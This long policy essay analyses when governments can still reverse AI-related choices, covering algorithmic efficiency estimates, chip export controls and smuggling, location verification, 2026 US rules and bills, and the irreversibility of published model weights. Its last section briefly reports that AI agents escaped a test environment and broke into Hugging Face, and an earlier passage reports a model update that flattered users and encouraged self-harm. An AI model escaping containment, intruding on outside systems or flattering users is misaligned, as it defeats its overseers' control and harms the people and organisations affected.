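The latest start date that still gives a two-thirds chance moves from 13 months away to nine, and then to two. Growth in the cluster hardly matters at the 60× rate, where better methods account for nearly all the progress. It matters a lot at the lower rates, and governments have more control over it than over research.

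### Why estimates of efficiency gains differ so widely

The rates of 3×, 6× and 60× come from published estimates. The most widely used is from Ho and colleagues (2024), who found that the pre-training compute needed to reach a given capability fell about 3× a year between 2012 and 2023. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of 6×, with results from 1× to 50× depending on the family of models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2× to 6×. The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, where Barnett works.

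To get the 60× figure, the author took each score on an index of AI benchmarks, found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to estimate how fast the minimum compute was falling. The weighted average of these estimates is about 60× a year, and the median is 16×. The individual estimates range from about 2× to 30,000×, and some are based on only two or three models. The author forecast 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

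A LessWrong reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were responsible for most of the result. The author removed them and still got 44×, with the median unchanged, and the reader conceded the point. But the reader still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks. When the two compared forecasts for one benchmark score, both thought a fall of about 13× in a year was likely and 3× was too low.

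Some of the disagreement comes from limited data. Companies rarely publish how much compute they used, and benchmarks stop being informative when models approach full marks. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho adds that his earlier work assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given time. They don't, and a critic calculated that correcting this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower. There is also little public data on post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant or teach it to reason step by step, although much recent progress has come from these stages.

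It is also unclear what the estimates measure. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better training data has mattered far more than better algorithms. This matters to governments because a rule that restricts research on algorithms would leave companies free to buy, filter and generate better data.

The gains also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of them to the switch to the transformer design that today's language models use and to a better balance between a model's size and its training data. Both changes help large runs much more than small ones. For a run of $10^{16}$ operations, a decade of progress may have reduced the computation needed by a factor of only 20, compared with thousands at the largest scales.

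This is weak reassurance about small clusters, because $10^{16}$ operations is a tiny run. One chip from the hypothetical sale could do it in 25 seconds, and 100 of those chips could do about $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations in six months. For runs of $10^{23}$ operations, Epoch AI puts the paper's estimate at 2.2× a year. That is slower than any of the three rates in the example, but it leaves out post-training and is extrapolated from experiments about 100,000 times smaller.

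### Which rate applies under a ban

MIRI's 60× rate measures how quickly others can cheaply match a capability that somebody has already reached. Catching up is easier than leading because developers know that the goal is attainable and can train a small model on the output of a large one (distillation). If the ban holds, nobody has trained the dangerous model, so there is nothing to copy from. The 60× rate therefore deserves less weight than the other two. With a weight of 10% instead of one-third, a start within 1.1 years would have a 90% chance of success. But the 60× rate would become relevant again as soon as one developer trained such a model, even if that developer kept the model secret and only its output got out.

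A ban could also change the rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if compute keeps growing, so capabilities stall when compute stops growing. Researchers might instead try to get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. That would be worse for a government relying on a compute threshold.

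AI systems that do AI research could raise $g$. In the simulations in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), progress speeds up without limit 49% of the time, even without additional compute or human researchers. The pace of efficiency gains accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether this happens, more than all the other inputs combined. The formula for $C$ assumes a constant $g$, so it gives a date that is too late if $g$ rises. Suppose $g$ starts at 3× a year and rises to 9× after one year and 81× after two. The closing date is then 2.0 years away instead of 4.2, and the last date to start is six months away instead of 2.7 years.

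Instead of three equally likely rates, a government could use a forecaster's whole range. Ho's best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, though he admits that his estimate might change from one day to the next. In the example with a cluster of fixed size, his median implies that the government could start six months from now and have an even chance of acting in time. For a 90% chance, it should have started about four months ago. Under MIRI's forecast of 20×, the start date for an even chance is two weeks away, so doubling the central rate brings that date forward by less than half a year.

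### Can anyone see the threshold in advance?

Barnett doubts that anyone can know the last date for acting. He writes that nobody knows how much spread of hardware is too much, or can tell before anyone trains an AI system what it will be able to do. Nor can anyone measure whether a given system could by itself set off the development of a dangerous one. Governments may learn where a threshold was only after they have passed it.

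His second point affects the weakest input in the example, the factor of 100. Estimating how much more compute a dangerous model needs requires knowing how dangerous a model of a given size will be. If the true factor is 10, the closing dates are 2.1, 1.3 and 0.6 years away, and even an immediate start works only at the 3× rate. If it is 1,000, an immediate start works at all three rates. A government that doesn't know whether the factor is 10 or 1,000 can't know whether its chance of success is one-third or close to 100%.

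Barnett is right that nobody can determine the date from the available evidence, but the method can work with a wide range of closing dates because $P(t)$ expresses uncertainty. Aengenheyster and colleagues could calculate the odds even though they expect people to recognise the crossing of a temperature threshold only in hindsight. However, they had a set of tested models, which AI policy lacks. The two-thirds in the compute example comes from three rates assumed to be equally likely, so nobody should treat it like a probability from a climate model.

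Some conclusions hold without a good estimate of the threshold. Shortening the lead time delays the last date for acting by the same amount whether the factor is 10 or 1,000. Slowing the spread of unmonitored chips also delays it in every case, although by less when methods improve quickly. Barnett's advice to act early can't be used to rank measures in this way, and it doesn't specify how early is early enough. No estimate of the date can settle whether a government should pay for a reversal now or wait to learn more, because that also depends on how bad each mistake would be.

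### The critique of tipping points

The language of thresholds has critics in climate science, and much of their criticism applies to dates like these. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, object that "tipping points" lumps together changes that are abrupt, changes that are irreversible and changes that are self-reinforcing. The loss of an ice sheet is irreversible and self-reinforcing, but not abrupt on a human timescale. The decline of Arctic summer sea ice seems to be neither irreversible nor self-reinforcing, but reviews of tipping points often include it.

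A single threshold may not exist. In at least some climate models, a major system of Atlantic currents sometimes collapses and sometimes survives under the same emissions. More research could never find a tipping temperature, because none exists. The same could be true of a market for AI services or the politics of a chip ban, where the outcome may depend on who wins a close election.

Kopp and colleagues also object that there is little evidence that such language leads to action, although researchers adopted it to create urgency. People respond better to threats that seem certain and close, and policy tends to change after a visible disaster. People also mistake political targets for physical limits. If the world passes 1.5 °C and nothing dramatic happens that year, scientists may lose credibility, and people who believed in the limit may decide that it is too late to act. Kopp and colleagues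 present several of these effects as hypotheses that still need testing. In one experiment they cite, reading about tipping points rather than gradual change made no significant difference to how controllable people thought climate change was.

A last start date calculated from a risk tolerance is a political benchmark in this sense, and it also risks encouraging fatalism. In the compute example, a government with a 5% risk tolerance has passed its point of no return, but it would still have a two-thirds chance of success if it started today. That is a strong reason to start for anyone who cares about the outcome. Similarly, in the climate example, a world that waits until 2040 and then follows the slower policy still has a 47% chance of staying below 2 K.

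Kopp and colleagues suggest that threshold language is useful in government when someone can name what each actor would do if, and only if, they knew the threshold was near. A general warning that society is approaching a point of no return on AI fails this test, but a date for extending chip monitoring passes because the actor and the action are part of the calculation.

### Crossing a threshold briefly

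A government that finishes late may still succeed. *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate* (Ritchie et al., 2021) shows that part of the climate system can pass its tipping threshold for a while and still recover if the warming reverses soon enough. A slow system, such as an ice sheet, can recover from a longer overshoot than a fast one, such as a monsoon.

The compute example also has a slow step, which is training. The threshold marks when a dangerous run becomes possible, but the irreversible event is a finished set of weights, which comes later. At the 60× rate, a government that starts today completes its monitoring four and a half months after the closing date. An owner who begins a six-month run on the closing date would still be training then. The owner could finish sooner by waiting for better methods that shorten the run, but even the best wait, about two months,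 produces a finished model five months after the closing date, about two weeks after the inspectors arrive.

An overshoot is harmless only if nothing irreversible happens during it. A delay of an hour may be too long if the irreversible step is copying a file, but a delay of some months may do only modest damage if the step is the gradual resale of chips or the retirement of experienced staff. Nobody should plan on an overshoot, since the two weeks in the example disappear if the owner can borrow a second cluster. But the chance that an overshoot will do little damage is a good reason to finish a reversal that is running late.

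### What early-warning signals could show

Some systems recover more slowly from disturbances as they approach a tipping point, because the forces that return them to their usual state weaken. Scientists call this critical slowing down. If a disturbance shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$, with $t$ in months, and $\lambda$ falls from 1 to 0.1, the recovery time, $1/\lambda$, grows from one month to ten. The correlation between one month's reading and the next also rises from 0.37 to 0.90. An observer can measure both warning signs without knowing why the system is weakening.

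Lenton, Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2023) argue in *Approach*, a chapter of the Global Tipping Points report, that forecasters can predict tipping points with some skill, as they do the weather, though never perfectly. They add that random events can tip a system without warning, and that nobody can yet estimate how far a social system is from tipping, because people keep changing their behaviour.

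In AI policy, slowing recovery would be most useful as a signal of dependence on AI services. Suppose a benefits office loses its AI system for a day each spring. Staff clear the backlog in two days the first year, six days the second and three weeks the third. This suggests that the office is losing the ability to work without the system, and managers could notice it long before anyone proposed switching the system off for good. They would need to check for other explanations, such as a heavier caseload or a cut in staff. The trend wouldn't give the last date for acting, but it would be a reason to look for one and perhaps to agree in advance on a recovery time that would trigger a reversal.

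The signal doesn't work where no force pulls the system back. Developers publish a model's weights in a single step, and the days before publication look like any others. Training methods don't return to a normal level after a breakthrough. For the compute threshold, officials would learn more by tracking the inputs directly: the least compute anyone has used to match last year's best model, the size of the largest unmonitored cluster, and how long a trial extension of monitoring takes.

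A market heading for lock-in may show no warning signs of this kind. In Arthur's model, nothing pulls one technology's lead back towards zero, so the market behaves the same at a lead of 20, one adopter short of lock-in, as it did at the start.

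## AI chips that have been sold or shipped abroad

A government that lets AI chips go abroad gives up possession of them and usually can't get them back on its own. It still has some influence, because the buyer will want repairs, software and, above all, more chips. How long that influence lasts depends on how badly the buyer needs these things and whether anyone else can supply them.

### What a seller can still withdraw

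| What the seller or its government withdraws | What happens to the chips already abroad |
|---|---|
| Licences for further sales | They keep running, but the buyer can't add to them or replace them |
| Repairs and spare parts | They run until they fail, and then the buyer has to find another repairer |
| Software updates | They run on the old software, which gradually stops supporting new tools |
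| Remote access to a data centre that the seller controls | The customer loses the use of them at once, but keeps any model it has already copied out |

Only the loss of remote access stops work immediately, which is the main attraction of renting compute out instead of selling chips.

Future chip sales are easy to start and stop, but stopping them does not bring back chips that customers already have. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that the Trump administration cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in exchange for 25% of the revenue. Within about a year, Nvidia told investors that it had stopped selling H200s under these licences, according to journalist Maggie Eastland.

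The United States could afford to buy back the chips smuggled into China. Smugglers may have moved 450,000 there in two years, and buying them back at the $30,000 a chip assumed for the hypothetical sale would cost $13.5 billion. That is about 2% of what the biggest American technology companies plan to spend on computing clusters this year. But as in the hypothetical sale, the host government could block the recall, because Beijing would have to let the buyers sell. The United States also doesn't know who has most of these chips.

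### How many chips are out of reach

Most AI chips are still in places where one government could find them. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that the United States hosted about 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, and the European Union less than 5%. Google alone holds about a quarter of the world total. This distribution could change fairly quickly. The paper's financial model ranks ten countries by the value of a typical data centre built there, and a one-year delay to American projects moves the United States from second place to fifth.

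Production is even more concentrated. The few factories that make virtually all advanced AI chips depend on a handful of suppliers for fast memory and for the machines that print the circuits. Barnett adds that new chip-making processes have taken decades to mature, so he doesn't expect production to spread soon. New chips should therefore remain easier to track than those already sold.

The estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips covers 2024 and 2025. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites it in an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and says the chips are equivalent to one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. If they were all connected and each were as fast as a chip in the hypothetical sale, they could complete a training run of $10^{26}$ operations in about six and a half days. But they are probably scattered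 among many owners, and perhaps no single owner has enough for a run of that size.

Estimates of the number of smuggled chips are very uncertain. American indictments and press investigations have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which give a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and CNAS, a think tank in Washington, have built statistical models to estimate the rest. Feldgoise points out that the total depends heavily on whether 50% or 90% of smuggled chips go undetected. If investigators had found 100,000 chips, the total would be 200,000 in the first case and a million in the second.

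Chips often pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before they reach the final user, and they can be diverted at each sale. The Business Times reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on 1 December 2026 that some of the company's chips had ended up in China. He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

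### Whether untracked chips age out

Chips wear out and become obsolete, so a government might hope that the untracked stock will shrink by itself. This depends on how fast new chips arrive. Assume that every chip lasts $L$ years and that the number arriving untracked grows by a factor $k$ each year. The chips that retire this year are those that arrived $L$ years ago, so

$$\frac{\text{retirements}}{\text{arrivals}} = k^{-L}.$$

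As long as chip arrivals keep growing, the stock grows too, however long each chip lasts. If arrivals double every year and chips last five years, one chip retires for every 32 that arrive. If chips last only three years, one retires for every eight that arrive.

Chip lifetime matters once arrivals level off. At 225,000 a year, the average implied by the smuggling estimate, the stock would settle at about 1.1 million chips if they last five years and 675,000 if they last three. If arrivals stopped, the last untracked chips would go out of service five or three years later, under the same two assumptions.

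Smuggled chips may stay in use longer than others. Owners who can buy newer chips will retire an old one when its electricity costs more than its work is worth, while those who can't have good reason to run it until it breaks. Older chips can still be useful for frontier training. Tang and Tran (2026) judged in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that sales of the H200, by then a generation behind Nvidia's best, would help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term. However, the owner of a smuggled chip can hardly send it back to the manufacturer for repair, which may shorten its life.

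Better training methods also make old chips more useful for the purpose that worries the exporter. Suppose 10% of the 450,000 chips fail each year and no new ones arrive, leaving about 266,000 after five years. If methods improve 3× a year, each remaining chip can then do the work of 243 today, so together they match about 65 million chips using today's methods. At that failure rate, the stock becomes less dangerous only if methods improve by less than about 11% a year, which is far below any of the central estimates discussed earlier. Waiting for chips to fail would therefore help only if governments had also restricted research.

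### How location verification works

Location verification could help a government notice a diverted chip in time to act. The version that CSET favours measures how long a signal takes to make a round trip between the chip and a trusted server. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets its answer within 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 800 km, so the chip is within 400 km. It could be in Singapore or much of Malaysia, but it can't be in mainland China. A slow answer proves much less, because congestion can delay the signal even when the chip is nearby.

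CSET's researchers compared this ping-based method with physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software, satellite positioning and inferring a chip's location from the networks it connects to. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four of the researchers' criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. The researchers still recommend inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on a suspicious result.

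Other researchers have also found the method practical. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that a software-only version seems feasible and relatively cheap, and suggests combining it with a central register of chips. A later IAPS publication, Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, presents several kinds of check that could be in place in about a year. That estimate covers only the checks themselves, and a government would need more time to pass a law requiring them.

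Critics doubt that knowing a chip's location is enough to tell how it is being used. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which could be running services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. It also argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale. CSET's comparison answers the feasibility objection fairly well, since an enforcement agency can find some chips that have moved without following every chip in real time. The objection about use is still valid, so a government that cares how chips are used also needs records of the data centre's customers.

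Feldgoise acknowledges that ping-based checks have serious limitations, and he doesn't expect any method to stop smuggling completely. The checks produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but he says nobody can know how much they would deter. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security is responsible for following up the leads, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained. If the bureau can investigate 50 leads a year and a system produces 5,000, most will go uninvestigated.

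### The November 2026 rule

The hypothetical exporter in the first section lost control over how the chips were used when the ship left, unless the seller had kept the keys. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) tries to keep some control by law. The rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows it will supply large amounts of compute to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

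The owner or operator of a data centre that already has the chips must also obtain a licence if the data centre later begins to supply a significant volume of compute to one of these companies. Data centres that were supplying such companies before the rule came out have 90 days from its effective date, until about 17 February 2027, to get one if they want to continue. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

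"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing power used in export rules. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), this capacity can be in one data centre or spread across several linked ones. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed for the hypothetical sale, 750 chips would need more than ten years to complete a run of $10^{26}$ operations, so the threshold is low enough to cover any customer training a leading model.

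Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access to rented chips could account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Rented chips are the easiest to take away from a Chinese developer, because the data centre can end the contract.

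The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the required reports are filed. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a further licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions that involve only preapproved entities.

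A foreign data centre that ignores the rule keeps its chips, but the United States can threaten to restrict its future supply. The rule explicitly includes this penalty for data centres that miss the 90-day deadline. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter licensing. These threats are strong against an owner who plans to buy the next generation of chips, but weak against one who already has enough for a single training run.

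The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had advised that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. The bureau had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it this power, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. If a court ruled that the bureau had exceeded its authority, the government would lose its control over how the chips are used, while the chips stayed where they were.

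### Three bills in the defence package

Three bills before Congress would put more of these controls into law, but none had passed by early December 2026. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to approve attaching them to the annual defence bill, Eastland reported, citing people familiar with the negotiations. Both chambers still had to vote on the final package, and the president had to sign it. Passage looked likely because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. However, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), also from 3 December, quoted the head of an advocacy group who put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at no more than 65%.

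The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200. The bill would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad and give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules. A Reuters explainer in The Standard says this could make it harder for future administrations to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales to China.

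The Match Act covers the machines that make chips. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, home to the equipment makers ASML and Tokyo Electron, and would then impose controls on foreign companies directly. An earlier version banned these companies from servicing certain machines already in China, but negotiators have softened the ban to a requirement for American permission. A government can block servicing long after a machine is sold, and the Match Act would preserve that option. Exporters of finished chips have only a weaker form of it.

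The Chip Security Act would require a mechanism for detecting whether exported chips have been diverted. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose this requirement, compared with 180 days in a May 2025 version. The department would also have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and, if it chose to require them, another two years to do so. A law enacted in December 2026 might therefore not lead to stronger mechanisms until December 2030. Rehman, who has no legal training, notes that the department could act before these deadlines.

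In that version, the requirement applies when somebody exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. It would do little about a chip already at its destination that stays there. The department could choose among several mechanisms, including periodic audits or inventories. Rehman objects that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced. Inventory software also isn't secure enough by CSET's criteria, so how well the requirement works depends heavily on which mechanism the department picks.

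Rehman's most useful suggestion concerns a clause that would allow but not require the department to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Such a register would help with ordinary enforcement now, and governments might need it later to verify a treaty. It is cheap to build while chips are being sold but very hard to reconstruct afterwards.

Nvidia has moved some way towards tracking chips, a technology that an industry group it belongs to had called untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report chips' locations for government audits. A company can impose a contract term like this faster than Congress can pass a law, but it can also drop the term when political pressure eases.

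### What a year's delay adds

When sales grow quickly, most of the chips ever sold are recent. If a company sells one unit in its first year and doubles its sales every year after that, it sells $1+2+4+8+16 = 31$ units in the first five years and 32 in the sixth. In general,

$$2^n = (1 + 2 + \dots + 2^{n-1}) + 1,$$

so one more year of untracked sales adds about as many chips as all the earlier years together. World compute capacity has grown even faster than this. The 2.6-fold growth that Epoch AI reported means that the additions in one year came to 1.6 times everything installed at its start. With flat sales there is much less of a hurry, since a sixth year adds only 20% to the first five.

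Applying this to smuggling shows how many chips smugglers might move during the extra time allowed by the longer deadline in the Chip Security Act. If the number of smuggled chips doubled between 2024 and 2025, the estimated total of 450,000 would consist of 150,000 in 2024 and 300,000 in 2025. At the same rate, smugglers would move 600,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2027. If the bill becomes law at the end of December 2026, about 700,000 chips would cross the border between day 180 and the new deadline at the end of 2027, more than the estimated total for 2024 and 2025.

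Nobody knows whether smuggling is doubling, and the new rule or the scandal around Nvidia may already have slowed it. A location check would stop only some of the 700,000 chips. If it stopped a tenth, the extra half-year would still mean 70,000 more smuggled chips, which is more than two-thirds of the hypothetical sale.

Announcing a restriction long before enforcing it can increase sales. Barnett warns that states expecting a future ban on advanced AI development might stockpile compute beforehand. A buyer who learns that chip tracking will start in a year has a similar reason to order early. Governments should therefore expect the stock of untracked chips to grow faster during a long notice period than past sales suggest.

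### Recalled chips and lost customers

Both sides of the argument over chip exports say the other's policy would be an irreversible mistake. Those who favour tighter controls say nobody can recall a chip after exporting it. Nvidia and some American officials say Chinese customers who switch to a Chinese supplier won't come back. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that shutting Nvidia out of China gives its Chinese rival Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and improve its chips.

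Both claims could be true. If so, a government would have to choose which loss to accept, so it would help to know what evidence would support each claim.

The best evidence on whether exported chips are hard to recall would be a record of attempts, showing how many of the diverted chips that investigators traced were recovered and whether that took the host government's cooperation. Prosecution counts don't show this, because an indictment can break up a smuggling ring without recovering any chips. Recall would look more feasible if the chips stay together in a few large, known buildings, since a later agreement could put those buildings under inspection, and less feasible if owners resell the chips in small lots.

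The claim about customers would gain support if Chinese companies that had switched to Huawei stayed with it after Nvidia's chips became legally available again at a similar price and performance. It would also help to know how much it costs a company to rewrite its software for a different chip. A fall in Nvidia's sales during a ban is very weak evidence for the claim, because a ban would reduce sales even if customers still preferred Nvidia.

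The reopening of H200 sales came close to such a test. Tang and Tran found in February 2026 that it didn't appear to be changing China's push to build its own AI chips and software. This weakens the case for selling chips to keep customers, because China seems determined to replace American chips whether or not it can buy them. It also somewhat supports the view that lost customers stay lost, since the Chinese government may not let them return. But the policy was only a few months old at the time, which is very early to judge it.

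Chinese companies' purchases suggest that many of them still want Nvidia's chips. In August 2026, Nvidia described its revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres as near zero. Yet Eastland reported that Nvidia's weaker chips still brought in $2.4 billion from China in the quarter that ended in October. Other buyers have paid smugglers or rented capacity abroad. The smuggling that makes recall so difficult is also evidence that years of export controls haven't driven these customers away. It doesn't show what they will do when Huawei's chips are as good as Nvidia's, which is what worries Huang.

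Arthur's model shows how the length of a ban could matter. Using the earlier numbers, suppose Nvidia leads Huawei by 10 adopters in China when a ban begins, and every new customer must then choose Huawei. After 31 customers, Huawei leads by 21 and the market is locked in, so lifting the ban would not change the outcome. If the ban ends after 20 customers, Huawei leads by 10 and Nvidia still has a 26% chance of winning the market back. Applying the model to the real market would require measuring how much each additional Huawei customer improves the product for the next one. If the effect is small, even a long ban may do little lasting harm to Nvidia's position.

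Lost customers are also easier to recover than lost chips, because Nvidia would profit from winning them back. It could offer discounts or pay to move their software, as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect. No company stands to earn anything similar by retrieving smuggled chips from a warehouse in China. If the American government regrets withholding chips, it can allow sales again and let Nvidia compete, but it would need Beijing's cooperation to get back chips already sold.

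A better argument for selling is that it makes customers depend on American chips, which the United States can later threaten to withhold. The November rule relies on this dependence. If data centres in Malaysia or Brazil could buy equally good chips from Huawei, the threat to cut off future supply would lose most of its force, and the US government would have less control over chips already abroad. But the more chips a customer has stockpiled, the less it needs the next shipment, so a government that sells to keep this influence has to be willing to stop while the buyer still needs more.

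## Model weights and published methods

A host government that changed its mind could help an exporter recover smuggled chips. It could do much less about a published model, because everyone who has downloaded the weights can make more copies for the price of a hard drive. Publishing weights is the clearest case of an irreversible choice if the goal is to restore the developer's control.

The largest open models now exceed the one terabyte that Barnett gives. On 27 July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*). *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, which takes about three and a half hours to transfer over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

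Despite its size, Kimi K3 can run on one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, according to the cloud company Vast.ai's guide *Kimi K3*. Yotta Labs' *Kimi K3 Hardware Requirements* (2026) reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for a commercial service. To stop people from running such a model, a government would therefore have to find clusters about a thousand times smaller than those it would watch to stop people from training one.

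### Trained, shared, public

Control over a model weakens when the developer finishes training it, when the weights first leave the developer, and when the public can download them.

| What has happened | Who can run the model | What a government can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has trained it | The developer | Monitor the developer's chips and guard the weights |
| The weights have left the developer | The developer and whoever received or stole a copy | Trace the copies and try to stop them from spreading |
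| The weights are public | Anyone with enough chips | Monitor or restrict the chips that could run it |

Publication happens on a known date, but a theft may stay secret for years, and a developer may not realise what a new model can do until somebody tests it. A government that plans to step in when weights leak therefore needs a way to detect leaks, or it will probably find out when the weights appear online.

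### Why nobody can prove a deletion

A developer that deletes a dangerous model can't prove the deletion to a rival state, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. He thinks tamper-proof logs of the training run might not solve it, because someone with access to the hardware could extract the weights through a side channel, for example by measuring the chips' power use. The developer has better access than any thief and may want to keep the model. Inspectors who arrive after training also can't rule out that somebody has already copied the weights.

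The difficulty is that a search that finds nothing is weak evidence when the hidden object is small. Say the rival state thinks there is a 20% chance that the developer kept a copy, and its inspectors would find a hidden drive 30% of the time. After a clean inspection, the chance that a copy exists is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.7}{0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8} \approx 15\%.$$

If the inspectors were looking for a secret data centre and had a 90% chance of finding one if it existed, a clean inspection would cut the same suspicion from 20% to about 2%.

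States that sign an agreement before anyone trains a dangerous model can concentrate on large training clusters. If they sign it afterwards, they also have to monitor what the developer's chips are running, perhaps indefinitely, and even that fails if a copy of the model has already left the developer's control.

### What happened to LLaMA and Stable Diffusion

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can withdraw the model. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published later that year. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI had no reliable way to stop anyone from using or sharing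 those copies.

Model weights can remain easy to download after their developer tries to withdraw them. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a language model it shared only with researchers it approved individually. Within weeks, somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets downloaders share pieces of a file with each other without a central server. VICE's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta appeared to be sending copyright takedown requests, and one copy on the code-sharing site GitHub did go offline. But CyberScoop found that the model was still easy to download through several torrents.

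In early 2025, the account huggyllama still offered the weights of *llama-7b*, a small version of Meta's Llama model, on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The account told visitors to use the weights only if Meta had given them access. The page recorded 193,615 downloads in the previous month and linked to hundreds of add-ons that people had built for the model.

The company Runway hosted a widely used copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, on Hugging Face until about August 2024, then took the page down. Software that fetched the model from the old address stopped working. When aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, asked for help with the missing page, another user recommended a repository with the same content. By late 2025, Hugging Face showed the figure 2.36 million beside that community copy, apparently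 its monthly downloads.

Download counts exaggerate the number of users, since automated systems often fetch the same file repeatedly. Neither case involved a government determined to stop the spread. Runway seems only to have closed its own page, and Meta had little reason to keep chasing copies of LLaMA after it published the weights of its successor, Llama 2, that July. A state that threatened prison for possession might well deter most casual users, but it would still fail to ensure that nobody had the model, because one person who kept a copy could start the spread again.

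### Whether the harm is irreversible too

A release that nobody can undo may still do little lasting harm, depending partly on what the model adds to what people could already get. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that when OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before its release, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. But two Chinese models that anyone could already download, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well, so on this test, at least, the release gave a would-be attacker almost nothing new.

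The argument is sound for a single release but much weaker for a series. Suppose each new open model scores two points above the best earlier one on some test of dangerous knowledge. Each developer can truthfully say its release adds little, but after ten releases the score has risen by 20 points. A government that compares each model only with the last one would see no reason to stop any of them.

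Harm also depends on whether defences improve. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* quotes a technology executive who says the company turned to open models because it couldn't access closed ones that were capable enough. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, a critic named Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

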